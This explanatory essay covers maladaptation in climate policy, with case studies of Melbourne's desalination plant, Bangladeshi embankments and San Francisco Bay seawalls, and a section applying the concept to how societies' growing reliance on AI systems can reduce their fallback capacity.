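# Maladaptation in climate policy and adjustments to AI that deepen dependence

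## What maladaptation means, and what counts as adapting to AI

Maladaptation is responding to a danger in a way that leaves someone more vulnerable than before. The term in this sense comes from climate policy, where some of the adjustments that governments, companies and households have made to drought, flood and heat have worsened later losses. *Addressing the risk of maladaptation to climate change* (Magnan, Schipper and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example from Nepal. During a drought in 2010, farmers dug ponds in a dry riverbed and pumped groundwater to their crops. When the rains returned, the river took a different course over the altered bed and flooded large areas that had not flooded before.

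Societies are also adjusting to artificial intelligence, often by handing functions to AI systems or coming to rely on them. Some of these adjustments may, as in Nepal, help people now but make them easier to harm later. Few writers on AI use the word "maladaptation", so most comparisons between the two fields are inferences and should carry less weight than the climate findings.

### The basic terms

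Mitigation means acting on the source of a danger. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines climate mitigation in its *Introduction to WGII AR6 Fact Sheets* as human intervention to reduce greenhouse gas emissions or to enhance the sinks, such as forests, that absorb them. Adaptation means adjusting society to reduce the harm from a danger that arrives anyway. The European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change's *Escalating climate impacts demand urgent coordinated adaptation across the EU* calls for both to advance together, because mitigation limits future warming and adaptation prepares people for the warming they can no longer avoid.

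Exposure is the presence of people and assets where a hazard can reach them. Vulnerability is how badly they are likely to be harmed if the hazard strikes. Two houses side by side on a flood plain have the same exposure, but the household with savings, an upper floor and a day's warning is less vulnerable. The IPCC's definition of vulnerability covers both sensitivity to harm and a lack of capacity to cope and adapt, so people who lose the means to deal with a hazard can become more vulnerable even if the hazard has not changed.

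Lock-in occurs when an earlier choice has made the alternatives too difficult or expensive to take up. A town that has put its housing, roads and tax base behind a sea wall could still move inland in principle, but moving becomes more expensive with every new building.

Chapter 1 of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (*AR6*) describes climate risk as the result of hazards, exposure, vulnerability and responses to climate change. An adaptation plan is one such response, so it can itself create risk, which is the idea behind maladaptation.

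### How the definition changed

Evolutionary biologists probably used the word "maladaptation" first, calling a species maladapted if it fits the environment of earlier generations but not the present one. *Maladaptation* (Barnett and O'Neill, 2010) traces the climate usage to Smit in 1993 and Burton in 1997. Burton called policies and practices maladaptive if they increase vulnerability. In 1998, Scheraga and Grambsch proposed a different test: a response is maladaptive if its side effects are as serious as the climate effects it avoids. A flood scheme that poisons a fishery might fail this test but pass Burton's, if it left nobody more vulnerable to the climate.

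In 2001 the IPCC's Third Assessment Report defined maladaptation by its effect on vulnerability. The first part of the definition covered any change in natural or human systems that inadvertently increases vulnerability to the climate. The second, narrower part covered "an adaptation that does not succeed in reducing vulnerability but increases it instead." Magnan and colleagues see unease in this wording, since the IPCC did not choose between planned adaptation that goes wrong and spontaneous change that happens to do damage. If ordinary development counts, then any badly sited housing estate is maladaptation, and the word adds little to the long-standing complaint that bad development makes people worse off.

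Barnett and O'Neill dealt with this in 2010 by restricting the term to action taken "ostensibly to avoid or reduce vulnerability to climate change" that harms, or increases the vulnerability of, other systems, sectors or social groups. They listed five ways this happens, including higher emissions and paths that limit later choices. Magnan and colleagues object to the word "other" because a response can also harm the people who carry it out. They prefer a definition by Juhola and co-authors, which covers both the intended beneficiaries and outsiders. Most of these accounts share the idea of a response that is meant to reduce vulnerability but increases it, for the same people later or for others.

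That core separates maladaptation, which adds to the danger, from adaptation that merely fails and wastes resources. If the ponds in Nepal had silted up within a week, the farmers would have lost their labour but been no worse prepared for the next flood. The distinction is harder to make in practice, and observers have misjudged some responses. Barnett and O'Neill repeat a warning from Agrawal and Perrin about herders who move their animals in a drought. Outsiders have often classed this migration as maladaptive, but detailed studies found it to be a long-established and rational way of protecting a livelihood. Observers therefore need to know what people would otherwise have done before calling their response maladaptive.

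Researchers also disagree about intention. The IPCC's current definition covers increased emissions, increased or shifted vulnerability, more inequitable outcomes and diminished welfare, "now or in the future", and says maladaptation is most often an unintended consequence. Shah, Haverkamp and colleagues (2025) reject that last part. Drawing on research into environmental injustice and colonialism, they argue that maladaptation now occurs on a global scale and is foreseeable. The two positions are fairly close, since planners can foresee an effect without wanting it. But on Shah and colleagues' view, planners who repeat a well-documented mistake are responsible for the harm because they could have foreseen it.

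### What the IPCC found in 2022, and what has come since

The IPCC's 2022 *Summary for Policymakers*, which gives maladaptation its own heading, reported with high confidence that evidence of it had increased across many sectors and regions since the previous assessment. It also warned, with high confidence, that maladaptive responses can lock in vulnerability, exposure and risk in ways that are difficult and expensive to change. The IPCC attributed maladaptation to planning that treats one sector or one risk in isolation and counts only short-term gains. One of its examples is fire suppression. In landscapes that have evolved with fire, putting out every fire degrades the ecosystem and leaves it less resilient to climate change.

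The IPCC found, again with high confidence, that maladaptation especially hurts Indigenous peoples, ethnic minorities, low-income households and informal settlements. *Maladaptation how not to cope with climate change* (The Jakarta Post, 2022) describes one way this can happen. Kwame Owusu-Daaku of the University of West Florida studied a modest fishing village near the Volta estuary in Ghana, where new sea barriers held back erosion. They worked so well that a large property developer, together with the local government, took over the land for beachfront chalets, and the villagers lost their homes. Owusu-Daaku calls this "maladaptation opportunism". The barriers made the land valuable, and the villagers they were meant to protect had too little power to keep it.

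To reduce maladaptation, the IPCC recommends, with very high confidence, planning that spans sectors and includes the affected groups, and timely steps that keep options open. It also advises planners to allow for the time adaptation takes and for uncertainty about how fast the climate will change.

More recent official documents are mainly about how little adaptation is happening and how late it is. According to a UN Environment Programme report presented in UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *Slow climate adaptation threatening lives and economies* (2025), 36 of the 172 countries with national adaptation plans had outdated ones. The programme wants these plans updated to minimise possible maladaptation. Its 2026 report put public international finance for adaptation at $28.2 to $31.7 billion in 2024, according to Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026). That is about a tenth of the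 $305 billion a year that developing countries will need by 2035. This shortage makes a wrong choice more damaging, because money spent on a harmful project can't go to a better one.

The European Commission's *European Climate Resilience Law* (2026), a proposal of 27 October, notes that member states assume different warming trajectories when they assess risk. The law would set a common reference trajectory and name an owner for each policy risk. Both steps would make it easier to see which assumptions a plan depends on and who must revise it, though neither would directly prevent maladaptation.

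### A continuum between good and bad adaptation

Chapter 17 of the IPCC's *AR6* places successful adaptation and maladaptation at opposite ends of a continuum (medium confidence), with a measure's position depending on place, time and who is judging (high confidence). *Navigating the continuum between adaptation and maladaptation* (Reckien, Magnan and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a scoring method with six criteria. Three concern whole systems: the effect on ecosystems, the effect on greenhouse gas emissions, and the potential for systemic change in society. The other three concern fairness and cover the effects on low-income people, on women and girls, and on marginalised ethnic groups.

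The team drew its case studies from a global collection of adaptation research, whose compilers had screened 2,032 articles. It scored individual responses from 1 (counterproductive) to 4 (a high contribution to adaptation), with 2 as the turning point between harm and benefit. It then averaged the scores within each of 24 broad options, weighting every criterion equally. The mean across all 24 was 2.3, so documented adaptation has done slightly more good than harm.

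| Type of response | Mean score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Changing diets and reducing food waste | 3.2 | Cuts emissions and could change land use on a large scale |
| Nature restoration | 2.8 | Strengthens ecosystems and stores carbon, though benefits vary between groups |
| Social safety nets | 2.8 | Strong evidence of gains for low-income people and women |
| Coastal accommodation, such as refitting houses | 1.7 | Small changes that tend to favour households headed by men |
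| Insurance | 1.4 | Excludes many poor households and encourages others to carry on as before |
| Hard coastal protection | 1.0 | Erodes neighbouring shores, causes emissions and favours wealthy areas |

None of the six criteria measures how much flood damage a sea wall prevents for the people directly behind it, unless they belong to one of the three disadvantaged groups, so a wall that stops floods can still score 1.0. The method also places merely incremental change at the negative end of the social criterion, so measures meant to keep a place as it is score lower. Hard coastal protection scores at the very bottom of the scale, which seems inconsistent with the team's statement that no option lies at either end.

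Reckien and colleagues also acknowledge that averages hide the local circumstances that decide whether a project succeeds, and that evidence on emissions and fairness is often missing. Equal weighting does not settle whether a small loss for a vulnerable group should cancel a small gain for an ecosystem. The ranking is better evidence about which kinds of response tend to go wrong than about any particular project.

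Design and implementation matter as much as the type of measure, so the same option can become more or less successful as adaptation. The team's Carbon Brief article, *Gauging the success of climate change adaptation* (2023), explains that insurance can move towards successful adaptation if its designers account for the people it leaves out, and that a safety net can become maladaptive if it misses those who need it most.

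### Adapting to AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) applies the climate distinction between mitigation and adaptation to AI. It describes a chain of events in which someone develops an AI capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm follows, and wider impacts follow from that. "Capability-modifying" measures act on the first two steps and correspond to climate mitigation. For example, a company might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or release it in stages to a limited set of users. Adaptation takes the capabilities and their spread as given and reduces the damage further down the chain.

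The paper divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Its example is a criminal who uses a language model to write spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to trick particular employees into giving up access to a company's systems. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, for instance by keeping staff names and contact details from the criminal. Defence makes the emails less likely to succeed once they arrive, through staff training, automatic warnings and tight limits on who can open sensitive files. Remedy limits the consequences once the criminal gets in. For example, the company might have planted misleading documents among the real ones.

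Bernardi and colleagues give several reasons for not relying on capability-modifying measures alone. Training an AI system to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic advertised the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, regulators would have to supervise ever smaller developers. Users can also strip safeguards from some models, and restrictions that block a bioterrorist may also block a student of virology. For these reasons, the paper presents adaptation as a complement to capability-modifying measures.

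The climate parallel appears in a footnote, where the researchers compare capability modification with cutting emissions. They do not discuss maladaptation, but one risk they describe comes close to it. Institutions may hand decisions to AI systems because the systems seem cheaper or better, and the systems' work and audit trails may then become too difficult for people to check unaided. The institutions would then turn to AI auditors, so one form of reliance would lead to another. The paper also mentions that overreliance could enfeeble people, and it treats all this as a danger that society should adapt to. The possibility that a measure adopted as adaptation could feed the same process is an extension of the paper's argument, not one of its findings.

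Extending the term to AI raises the old dispute over the 2001 definition. A bank that buys an AI system to detect AI-written fraud is adapting to AI in the paper's sense. A hospital that buys one to read scans faster is not responding to a danger from AI, so its case looks more like ordinary development. Under Barnett and O'Neill's definition, only the bank's purchase could count as maladaptation. The hospital can still end up more vulnerable through much the same mechanism, but the term fits its case more loosely.

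### When reliance raises vulnerability

Delegation means handing an AI system a task or decision that a person used to handle. Dependence means relying on a system that could not be withdrawn without serious loss. The two differ in fallback capacity, the share of a function that people could still perform if the system failed or someone switched it off.

Suppose a hospital needs 1,000 scans read each week and delegates most of them to an AI system. If its radiologists could still read 900 by working longer hours, fallback capacity is 90 per cent, and a week's outage would cause a backlog. Some years later, several radiologists have retired without being replaced, and those who remain could read only 400. Fallback capacity has fallen to 40 per cent, and the same outage would leave most patients without a diagnosis. The hospital has become more dependent on the AI system without delegating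 more work to it. Subtle errors are harder to deal with than an outage because they are harder to notice, and the hospital needs people who can still recognise a wrong reading.

Dependence is not always harmful. Modern hospitals depend on electricity, and few people would want them to give it up. Hospitals keep backup generators, which Bernardi and colleagues list among their examples of remedy. Pocket calculators are a milder case. Many people who use them have become slow at long division, but calculators are cheap, come from many makers and rarely all fail at once. Reliance adds little vulnerability when people can replace the system quickly, do without it for a while, or bear the loss. It makes people more vulnerable when the function is important, substitutes are scarce and fallback capacity has shrunk. The vulnerability is greater still when many users depend on one supplier and would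 lose the service together.

Even then, the trade may be a good one. A system can reduce the harm people suffer in an average year and still make them more vulnerable, meaning that they would suffer more in the rare year when it fails. Whether to accept that trade depends on how often failures occur, how bad they are, what the alternatives would have cost and whether people can reverse the decision. One of the paper's remedies for harmful AI decision-makers is to remove them from power, as competition authorities break up abusive companies. An institution can do this only while it still employs people who can take the work back. If many institutions lost that ability together, the result would resemble the hypothesized process of gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces humans in many small steps and they could permanently lose influence.

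## Melbourne's desalination plant and the five ways adaptation can do harm

Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria, had below-average rainfall every year from October 1996 until at least 2009. In 2007, during the Millennium Drought, the state's Premier declared a water crisis and announced two large projects. A desalination plant at Wonthaggi, on the coast south-east of the city, would turn seawater into as much as 150 billion litres of drinking water a year. The Sugarloaf Pipeline would carry another 75 billion litres a year from irrigation districts in the north of the state. From March 2008 the city's reservoirs averaged less than 30 per cent full.

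In *Maladaptation*, Barnett and O'Neill of the University of Melbourne used the two projects to illustrate their five pathways, and concluded that the projects showed all five. They wrote in October 2009, when the reservoirs were still low and construction had barely begun, so their conclusions were forecasts. Each pathway is defined by comparing an action with its alternatives, because every way of supplying a city with water has drawbacks. High emissions, for example, count against a desalination plant only if the city could have obtained or saved the same water with lower emissions.

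### The five pathways

An adaptation can worsen climate change by raising greenhouse gas emissions. Desalination uses a lot of electricity to force seawater through fine membranes at high pressure. Barnett and O'Neill cite an official inquiry's estimate that operating the plant would emit more than 900,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. The state planned to offset all the plant's power use by buying renewable energy, according to NS Energy (2009). Barnett and O'Neill reply that the new renewable capacity would equal 70 to 90 per cent of what already existed, and that without the plant this capacity could have cut existing emissions instead. Their reply assumes that someone would have paid for the new wind farms anyway. If the state was buying the energy only because of the plant, cancelling the plant would also have cancelled the wind farms.

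Adaptation can also do the most harm to the people least able to bear it. The plant's site included thirteen places significant to the Bunurong Aboriginal community, who strongly opposed the plant. The two projects would cost at least A$4.25 billion, which the city's wholesale supplier, Melbourne Water, expected to recover by raising the price of water by about 11 per cent a year from 2009 to 2013. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on water and have fewer ways to cut their use. Tenants, for example, can't easily install a rainwater tank. In 2026 two of the city's three water retailers added the cost of that year's desalinated water to usage charges, which tenants pay, according to the Essential Services Commission's *Regulator releases final decision on Melbourne Water's prices* (2026).

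A third kind of harm is a high opportunity cost, meaning that the alternatives would have done less damage or cost less. Barnett and O'Neill point to a proposal to pump highly treated wastewater into the reservoirs. It would have supplied 42 per cent more water than the plant and pipeline together for 60 per cent of the cost, or less than half the price per litre. They also cite research suggesting that rainwater tanks on houses with large roofs would be cheaper than the planned projects. However, the wastewater estimate came from a 2003 government paper and may have been out of date by 2007. Tanks also depend on rain, which was failing at the time.

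The Productivity Commission, Australia's federal economic advisory body, also thought the spending excessive. In *Australia's urban water sector* (2011), it estimated that inefficient additions to supply in Melbourne and Perth could cost up to A$4.2 billion over 20 years. But overpaying for water makes people more vulnerable only if the money would otherwise have protected someone.

The fourth pathway is the most concerned with dependence. A response does harm by weakening people's reasons to adapt for themselves, for instance by encouraging unnecessary dependence on others or penalising those who acted early. During the drought, many Melbourne households collected rainwater, reused water from sinks and washing machines, took shorter showers and replanted their gardens with native species. The government had encouraged this cheaply through rebates and public education. Barnett and O'Neill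 believed that saving water had become a social norm, and predicted that the two projects would stifle it by shifting responsibility to the government. Households have less reason to save water if they expect the desalination plant to make up any shortage, and those that have already bought tanks must help pay for the plant as well.

Later figures give this prediction little support. During the drought the state set a target of 155 litres per person per day. In March 2019, two years after the plant began regular deliveries, The New Daily (2019) reported that people were using 161 litres. By September 2026 they were using 159 litres, according to Eco News' *Melbourne's Annual Water Outlook* (2026), although the target had tightened to 150. Use therefore barely changed over seven years that included the plant's largest orders. Permanent restrictions on hosing and sprinklers, publicity campaigns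 and higher bills may all have helped, and people might have saved more if the government had never built the plant. But the government kept asking people to save water, and they did not go back to using it freely.

The city as a whole has nevertheless become dependent on the plant. Its population has grown, and the Victorian Government (2026) acknowledges that in an average year Melbourne already uses more water than its catchments can reliably supply. The city could now close the plant only by finding another source or cutting consumption sharply. The plant did not necessarily cause this dependence, since the population might have grown just as fast without it.

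Saving water at home also has drawbacks, which Barnett and O'Neill leave out. The Productivity Commission estimated that water restrictions cost Australians more than A$1 billion a year in lost consumption alone. According to Eco-Business' *Desalination timetable lashed by productivity chief*, Wendy Craik, who led the commission's inquiry, added the expense of tanks and grey-water systems and the nuisance of planning one's life around watering the lawn. Relieving households of some of this effort is a benefit, but it becomes dangerous if they lose habits or equipment that the city would need if the central supply fell short.

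The last pathway is path dependence, in which commitments to large projects make it hard to change course later. Barnett and O'Neill worried that Melbourne would have fewer options if the climate changed in unexpected ways. According to the Victorian Government, the private consortium AquaSure financed the A$3.5 billion construction cost and is recovering it, along with the cost of upkeep, through payments that run until 2039. The water orders are much more flexible, because the state can choose each year to order no water or as much as 150 billion litres.

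### What the plant has supplied and what it has cost

AquaSure finished commissioning the plant on 17 December 2012, according to the Department of Treasury and Finance's *Victorian Desalination Project*. By then rain had refilled the reservoirs to about 81 per cent. Apart from 23.9 billion litres produced during testing, the plant delivered nothing until the 2016–17 financial year. According to Victorian Government figures, it delivered 505 billion litres in the ten years to mid-2026, about a third of what it could have produced.

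Water orders have risen and fallen with the weather. The government ordered 125 billion litres in each of the three years from 2019–20, according to Parker (2026) in *Melbourne orders 150GL of water from Victorian desalination plant*. Storages were at 49.8 per cent when the first of these deliveries began, SBS reports in *Desal tops up Melbourne water storages*. After a wet La Niña year, the government cut the next order to 15 billion litres, according to South East Water's *Desal Water Order Balances Bills And Water Security*. The government ordered 50 billion litres for 2025–26 and the maximum, 150 billion, for 2026–27.

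The state pays AquaSure in two parts. A usage payment covers the cost of making whatever water the state orders, and a security payment covers construction and maintenance even if it orders none. The Essential Services Commission's *Melbourne Water Final Decision* (2026) allows A$2,433 million for security payments over the five years from July 2026, which is 44 per cent of Melbourne Water's operating expenditure. The regulator's draft decision counted a further A$621 million of these payments as capital spending. The two amounts total about A$610 million a year, or roughly A$250 for each of the 2.4 million customers who ultimately pay. If the early payments were similar, they came to more than A$2 billion over the three and a half years from commissioning to July 2016, during which the plant supplied no water. Running the plant adds much less to bills. The 125-billion-litre order for 2019–20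 added about A$10 to the average household's bill, according to SBS's *Households pay for Vic desalination order*.

In 2009 the project's official price was A$1.37 per thousand litres, according to NS Energy. The calculation assumed full production in every year of the almost 28-year contract. It also divided a discounted cost, in which future dollars count for less than present ones, by an undiscounted volume of water, which made each litre look cheaper than it was. As a rough comparison, ten years of security payments at today's rate, divided by the 505 billion litres actually delivered, come to about A$12 per thousand litres before any production costs.

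The plant has helped modestly in the latest dry spell. Storages fell from 90.7 per cent in March 2024 to 78.1 per cent a year later, the largest annual drop since the peak of the Millennium Drought, according to the Victorian Government. By April 2026 they were at 67.2 per cent. Eco News reports that they recovered to 69.3 per cent by September, and that desalination supplied more than a third of the winter's 106-billion-litre rise. Without that water and the previous year's 50 billion litres, the reservoirs would have been about 65 per cent full. The water corporations warned that a dry spring could bring restrictions even with the plant running.

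### Judging the decision by what planners knew

Neither the idle years nor the record order of 2026 shows whether the government was right to build the plant. A homeowner who buys insurance hasn't made a mistake if the house never burns down, and one who goes without has only been lucky. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, judging a decision fairly means looking at what the people making it knew or could have found out, including how likely each outcome seemed and what else they could have done.

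In 2007 the government had good reason to fear that the drought would not end. Rain had been scarce for a decade, and climate projections showed much less water flowing into rivers. Professor Langford argued that Melbourne could no longer rely on dams, according to a critical *Submission to Productivity Commission Inquiry into Australia's Urban Water Sector*. He favoured both a desalination plant and compulsory water saving in the home, so he evidently thought the two were compatible.

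The government also had the estimates for wastewater recycling and rainwater tanks, so the complaint about opportunity cost does not depend on hindsight, and it remains the strongest of the five. Timing is harder to judge. Craik thought that delaying Sydney's desalination plant could have saved about A$1 billion, because waiting lets governments learn whether the rain will return. But waiting is safe only if they can build faster than the reservoirs empty. Melbourne's storages dropped by 30 per cent in 18 months from 2006, while the plant took five and a half years from announcement to commissioning. If the drought had lasted, the plant would have opened too late to prevent the worst of it.

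Tubi and Williams argue in *Beyond binary outcomes in climate adaptation* (2020) that debates tend to class responses as either adaptive or maladaptive and so overlook the wide range of outcomes in between. They reviewed the research on both concepts and drew up a matrix of the main benefits and harms of large desalination plants. They argue that considering benefits and harms together gives a fuller account of how the effects are distributed across places and over time, shows decision-makers the unavoidable trade-offs, and raises questions about the politics that lead to a project and result from it.

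Their approach lists each effect separately, whereas placing a project at a single point on a continuum would average the effects out. The Melbourne plant makes the whole city safer in a drought, raises usage charges for many tenants and occupies land that matters to the Bunurong. To choose whether to build, a minister would still have to decide how much each effect matters and compare the result with a similar list for water recycling or rainwater tanks.

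### When idle capacity is worth paying for

Spare capacity works like insurance. People pay a known sum every year to avoid a large loss in a rare bad year. At about A$610 million a year, Melbourne's plant would break even if there were a one-in-twenty chance each year of a shortage in which its water prevented about A$12 billion of losses. If the chance were one in fifty, it would have to prevent about A$30 billion. A city might reasonably pay more than this, because higher bills are much easier to bear than the catastrophe of running out of water. It should still check whether a smaller plant or a recycling scheme would give the same protection for less.

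The plant also has to start producing water before anyone knows whether the city will need it. In a drought the reservoirs can lose up to 20 per cent in one year, which is more than the plant can produce, so the Victorian Government orders water while the reservoirs are still fairly full. Some of that water will turn out to be unnecessary. Heavy rain followed the three large orders from 2019 to 2022, and by March 2024 the reservoirs were over 90 per cent full.

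Barnett and O'Neill were sceptical of the insurance argument. Their example was a US$34 million desalination plant in Santa Barbara, California, which they believed had never been used. The city called the plant an insurance policy, but they suspected that the city was keeping it because of the money already spent on it. The plant had in fact run for three months in 1992 before the rains returned, according to Montecito Journal's *Desalination Celebrates One-Year Anniversary*. In July 2015, during an exceptional drought, the city council voted unanimously to reactivate it. The mayor called desalination "a last resort", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Santa Barbara to spend $55 million on desalination plant* (2015). The plant has supplied water again since May 2017 and can meet about 30 per cent of the city's demand, according to the City of Santa Barbara.

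The sunk-cost verdict therefore looks wrong in hindsight, but the plant was also poor insurance. The city had sold parts of it to a Saudi company after the shutdown, the Press Herald reported, so restarting it meant rebuilding much of it. The work cost US$71 million, according to the Associated Press (2017). That was more than twice the original price, without adjusting for inflation, for less than half the original capacity. Water began to flow 22 months after the vote. Melbourne's contract reduces this risk because AquaSure receives the security payment only if it shows that the plant could fill an order.

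## Embankments and seawalls that increase later losses

Flood defences can make later floods more damaging, whereas Melbourne's desalination plant did harm mainly through its high cost. Defences can encourage people to settle on land that will one day flood, cut off the silt that keeps a delta above the sea, or push water onto other people's shores. They also prevent many floods, and a fair assessment has to count that benefit.

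### Building behind a levee

A levee, also called an embankment or dike, is a raised bank that keeps a river or the sea off low-lying land. Once it stops the frequent small floods, the land behind it becomes more attractive, so people and businesses move in and build there. A flood big enough to overtop or breach the levee then does more damage than it would have before the levee was built. The American geographer Gilbert White drew attention to this problem in 1945, and researchers now call it the levee effect.

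In 1964, new levees went up around Char Jabbar, a village on the coast of what is now Bangladesh, and many people moved in behind them. In November 1970, a cyclone drove the sea over the levees, and the flood killed about 6,000 people. The cyclone devastated much of the coast, so villagers would probably have died even without the levees, but fewer people would have been living there.

A simple formula shows how a levee can raise losses even if it works as designed:

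expected yearly loss = yearly chance of flooding × value exposed × share destroyed

The expected loss is a town's average yearly loss over a very long time. The figures in this table are invented and assume that any flood that enters the town destroys half of what it reaches.

| | No levee | Levee, same assets | Levee, after growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of flooding | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
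| Value exposed | 100 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Expected yearly loss | 5 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Loss in a single flood | 50 | 50 | 750 |

The levee makes flooding ten times rarer, so assets have to grow more than tenfold before the expected loss exceeds its old level. Less growth is needed if people also become more vulnerable. Residents who have never seen a flood may stop raising their floors or planning an escape route. If a flood then destroyed three-quarters of what it reached, assets of about 670 would be enough to cancel the benefit.

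The average also doesn't show whether a town can recover from each loss. A town can probably rebuild after losing 50 every ten years or so, but a loss of 750 might ruin it.

A levee that raises expected flood losses can still be worthwhile, because people also gain from what they build behind it. Suppose investment there earns 1 percentage point a year more than it would in the next-best place. The 1,400 of new assets then earn an extra 14 a year, while expected flood losses rise by 2.5. The town gains overall if the levee costs less than the difference, 11.5 a year. But if the same businesses would have done just as well on higher ground, the town has taken on the risk without any benefit. The gains and losses may also go to different people, since a developer can sell the houses long before a flood.

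Earlier evidence for the levee effect came from high-income countries. Ferdous, Wesselink and colleagues (2019) looked for it in a poor country in *The levee effect along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh*. The Jamuna suits this purpose because areas along it have had different levels of protection since the 1960s, when the government built a long levee on the west bank and none on the east.

People have settled more densely behind the levee. In one protected district on the west bank, population density rose by about 22 people per square kilometre a year over roughly three decades, to 1,730. In an unprotected district across the river, it rose by 10 a year, to 1,100. The west-bank towns of Gaibandha and Sirajganj grew at about the same rate before the levee was built, but afterwards Sirajganj, which has stronger defences, grew much faster.

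The evidence on deaths is weaker. When the Jamuna rose to a record level in 2017, the flood covered a similar share of the land in a protected rural area and an unprotected one, but it killed 3 people per 100,000 in the protected area and 1 per 100,000 in the unprotected one. The rates in the two towns were 2 per 100,000 in Sirajganj and 1 in Gaibandha. The rural areas had only about 111,000 and 146,000 inhabitants, so the difference between them is roughly three deaths against one or two, which could easily be due to chance.

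Even the settlement figures do not prove that the levee caused the growth. People may have come for jobs, and the government strengthened the defences at Sirajganj in the 1990s to protect a town that already existed. The hydrologist Giuliano Di Baldassarre and his co-authors have argued that growth behind a levee also creates demand for a higher levee, which encourages more growth. After several rounds, the town can only keep raising the levee.

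### Embankments that stopped the land from rising

Coastal Bangladesh lies in the delta of the Ganges and Brahmaputra, which carry an estimated billion tons of sand and silt towards the sea every year. The soft soil slowly compacts. Tides and floods make up for this by spreading fresh silt over the land, which stays high only while silt keeps arriving.

Villagers traditionally worked with this process by building temporary earth banks in the dry season to keep out salt water and removing them in the wet season to let the silt in. After severe floods in the 1950s, the government began replacing these banks with permanent embankments, partly to grow more rice. It enclosed whole islands to make polders, the Dutch word for areas of low land inside a ring of dikes. Rogers and Overeem count 139 polders and about 6,000 kilometres of dikes in *Doomed to drown?*.

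*Flood risk of natural and embanked landscapes on the Ganges-Brahmaputra tidal delta* (Auerbach, Goodbred and colleagues, 2015) compared islands embanked since the 1960s with the neighbouring Sundarbans, a mangrove forest with no embankments. The islands had lost 1 to 1.5 metres of elevation, while the forest's elevation had stayed comparatively stable. The researchers attributed the loss to a lack of new silt, faster compaction, the removal of trees and a larger tidal range across the region.

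Clearing and farming the land would have lowered it somewhat even without embankments. According to Vanderbilt University's *Flood control efforts in Bangladesh exacerbate flooding, threaten millions* (2015), the loss of mangrove roots lowered the surface of one island, Polder 32, by about 20 centimetres, and the drying soil shrank by another 40. Average high tides outside the embankments had also risen by nearly a metre in 50 years, and global sea-level rise explained less than a tenth of that. The researchers attributed most of the rise to the embankments, which left the incoming tide fewer places to spread out.

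The embankments kept the tide out for decades, so few people noticed how low the island had become. In May 2009, Cyclone Aila broke through them. All 40,000 inhabitants of Polder 32 lost their homes, and most had to live on small patches of high ground until workers finished closing the breaches two years later. While the breaches were open, the island was so low that tides covered most of it for almost ten hours a day. The nearby forest flooded for only about two hours, and only during the highest tides of the month.

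The tides also left an average of 37 centimetres of new soil on Polder 32 in those two years, which Auerbach and colleagues equate to decades of normal sedimentation. They concluded that controlled breaches might raise other polders. Later measurements fit their explanation. *Elevation Dynamics Between Polders and the Natural Sundarbans of the Ganges-Brahmaputra Delta* reports that the forest floor gained height faster than the surface of Polder 32 over about eight years. Some of the polder's gain seems to have come from soil washing off its embankments.

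Low land is also harder to drain after rain. Silt that once settled on the fields now settles in the rivers and canals, raising their beds until water can no longer run out of the polders. Poor maintenance makes this worse. In the coastal districts of Koyra and Shyamnagar, nearly half the sluice gates do not work, according to *Climate Change, Ecological Modernization, and Disaster Management*.

In the early 1990s, after months of standing water, some farmers on two river systems cut gaps in their embankments, and the government arrested people for it. Within a few years the land inside had risen by a metre or more and the rivers had deepened, so the fields drained again. The government has since tried to copy the method, which it calls tidal river management. *As Sea Levels Rise, Bangladeshi Islanders Must Decide* (2018) describes a project at Beel Pakhimara, where workers dug a canal in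 2015 to let a river into a 660-hectare hollow. Parts of the hollow gained half a metre of soil, mostly near the canal, and neighbouring villages dried out.

The people who farmed the hollow lost several years of harvests to the project. One smallholder, Hanif Sardar, said that the big landowners received compensation while he got nothing for his fifth of a hectare. In 2012 a crowd rioted as officials prepared to flood another hollow, and the government suspended work there. Disputes like these are a large part of why the embankments are hard to undo. "You can't remove the polders now," said Anisul Haque, a flood modeller at the Bangladesh University of Engineering and Technology. Engineers know how to let the silt back in, but millions of people now live and farm on the land it would have to cover.

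### Pushing water onto other shores

A seawall can also protect the people behind it while making flooding worse for their neighbours. In a bay, gently sloping shores absorb some of the incoming tide's energy and give high water room to spread. A seawall removes that room and reflects the tide back into the bay, which can raise water levels elsewhere.

In *Economic evaluation of sea-level rise adaptation strongly influenced by hydrodynamic feedbacks*, Hummel, Griffin and colleagues (2021) estimated the size of this effect in San Francisco Bay. They divided the shore into 30 segments between 5 and 75 kilometres long. In a computer model of the tides, they walled off one segment at a time, left the others as they were, and raised the sea by 50, 100, 150 or 200 centimetres. They then used the depth of water at each building to estimate the damage from a single flood.

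The largest transfer of damage came from walling off the Santa Clara Valley, at the southern end of the bay. With two metres of sea-level rise, the wall caused $723 million of extra damage elsewhere and flooded about 5,900 more people. In most cases, though, a wall prevented more damage than it caused. Protecting the shore around Belmont and Redwood City, for example, cut the region's total losses by more than $1 billion at every sea level, even though some neighbours suffered more damage. The region could in principle compensate them and still lose less overall. But with two metres of sea-level rise, walls along two segments, Napa–Sonoma and Mowry, raised total damage by $293 million and $194 million respectively, because low land that had stored floodwater no longer did so.

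A seawall's effect on a neighbouring area can reverse as the sea rises. With 50 centimetres of rise, a wall at San Mateo closes off a channel that would otherwise carry water to Foster City next door, and prevents 6.5 million cubic metres of flooding in the neighbouring segment. At 150 centimetres, the same wall adds 1.1 million cubic metres of flooding there.

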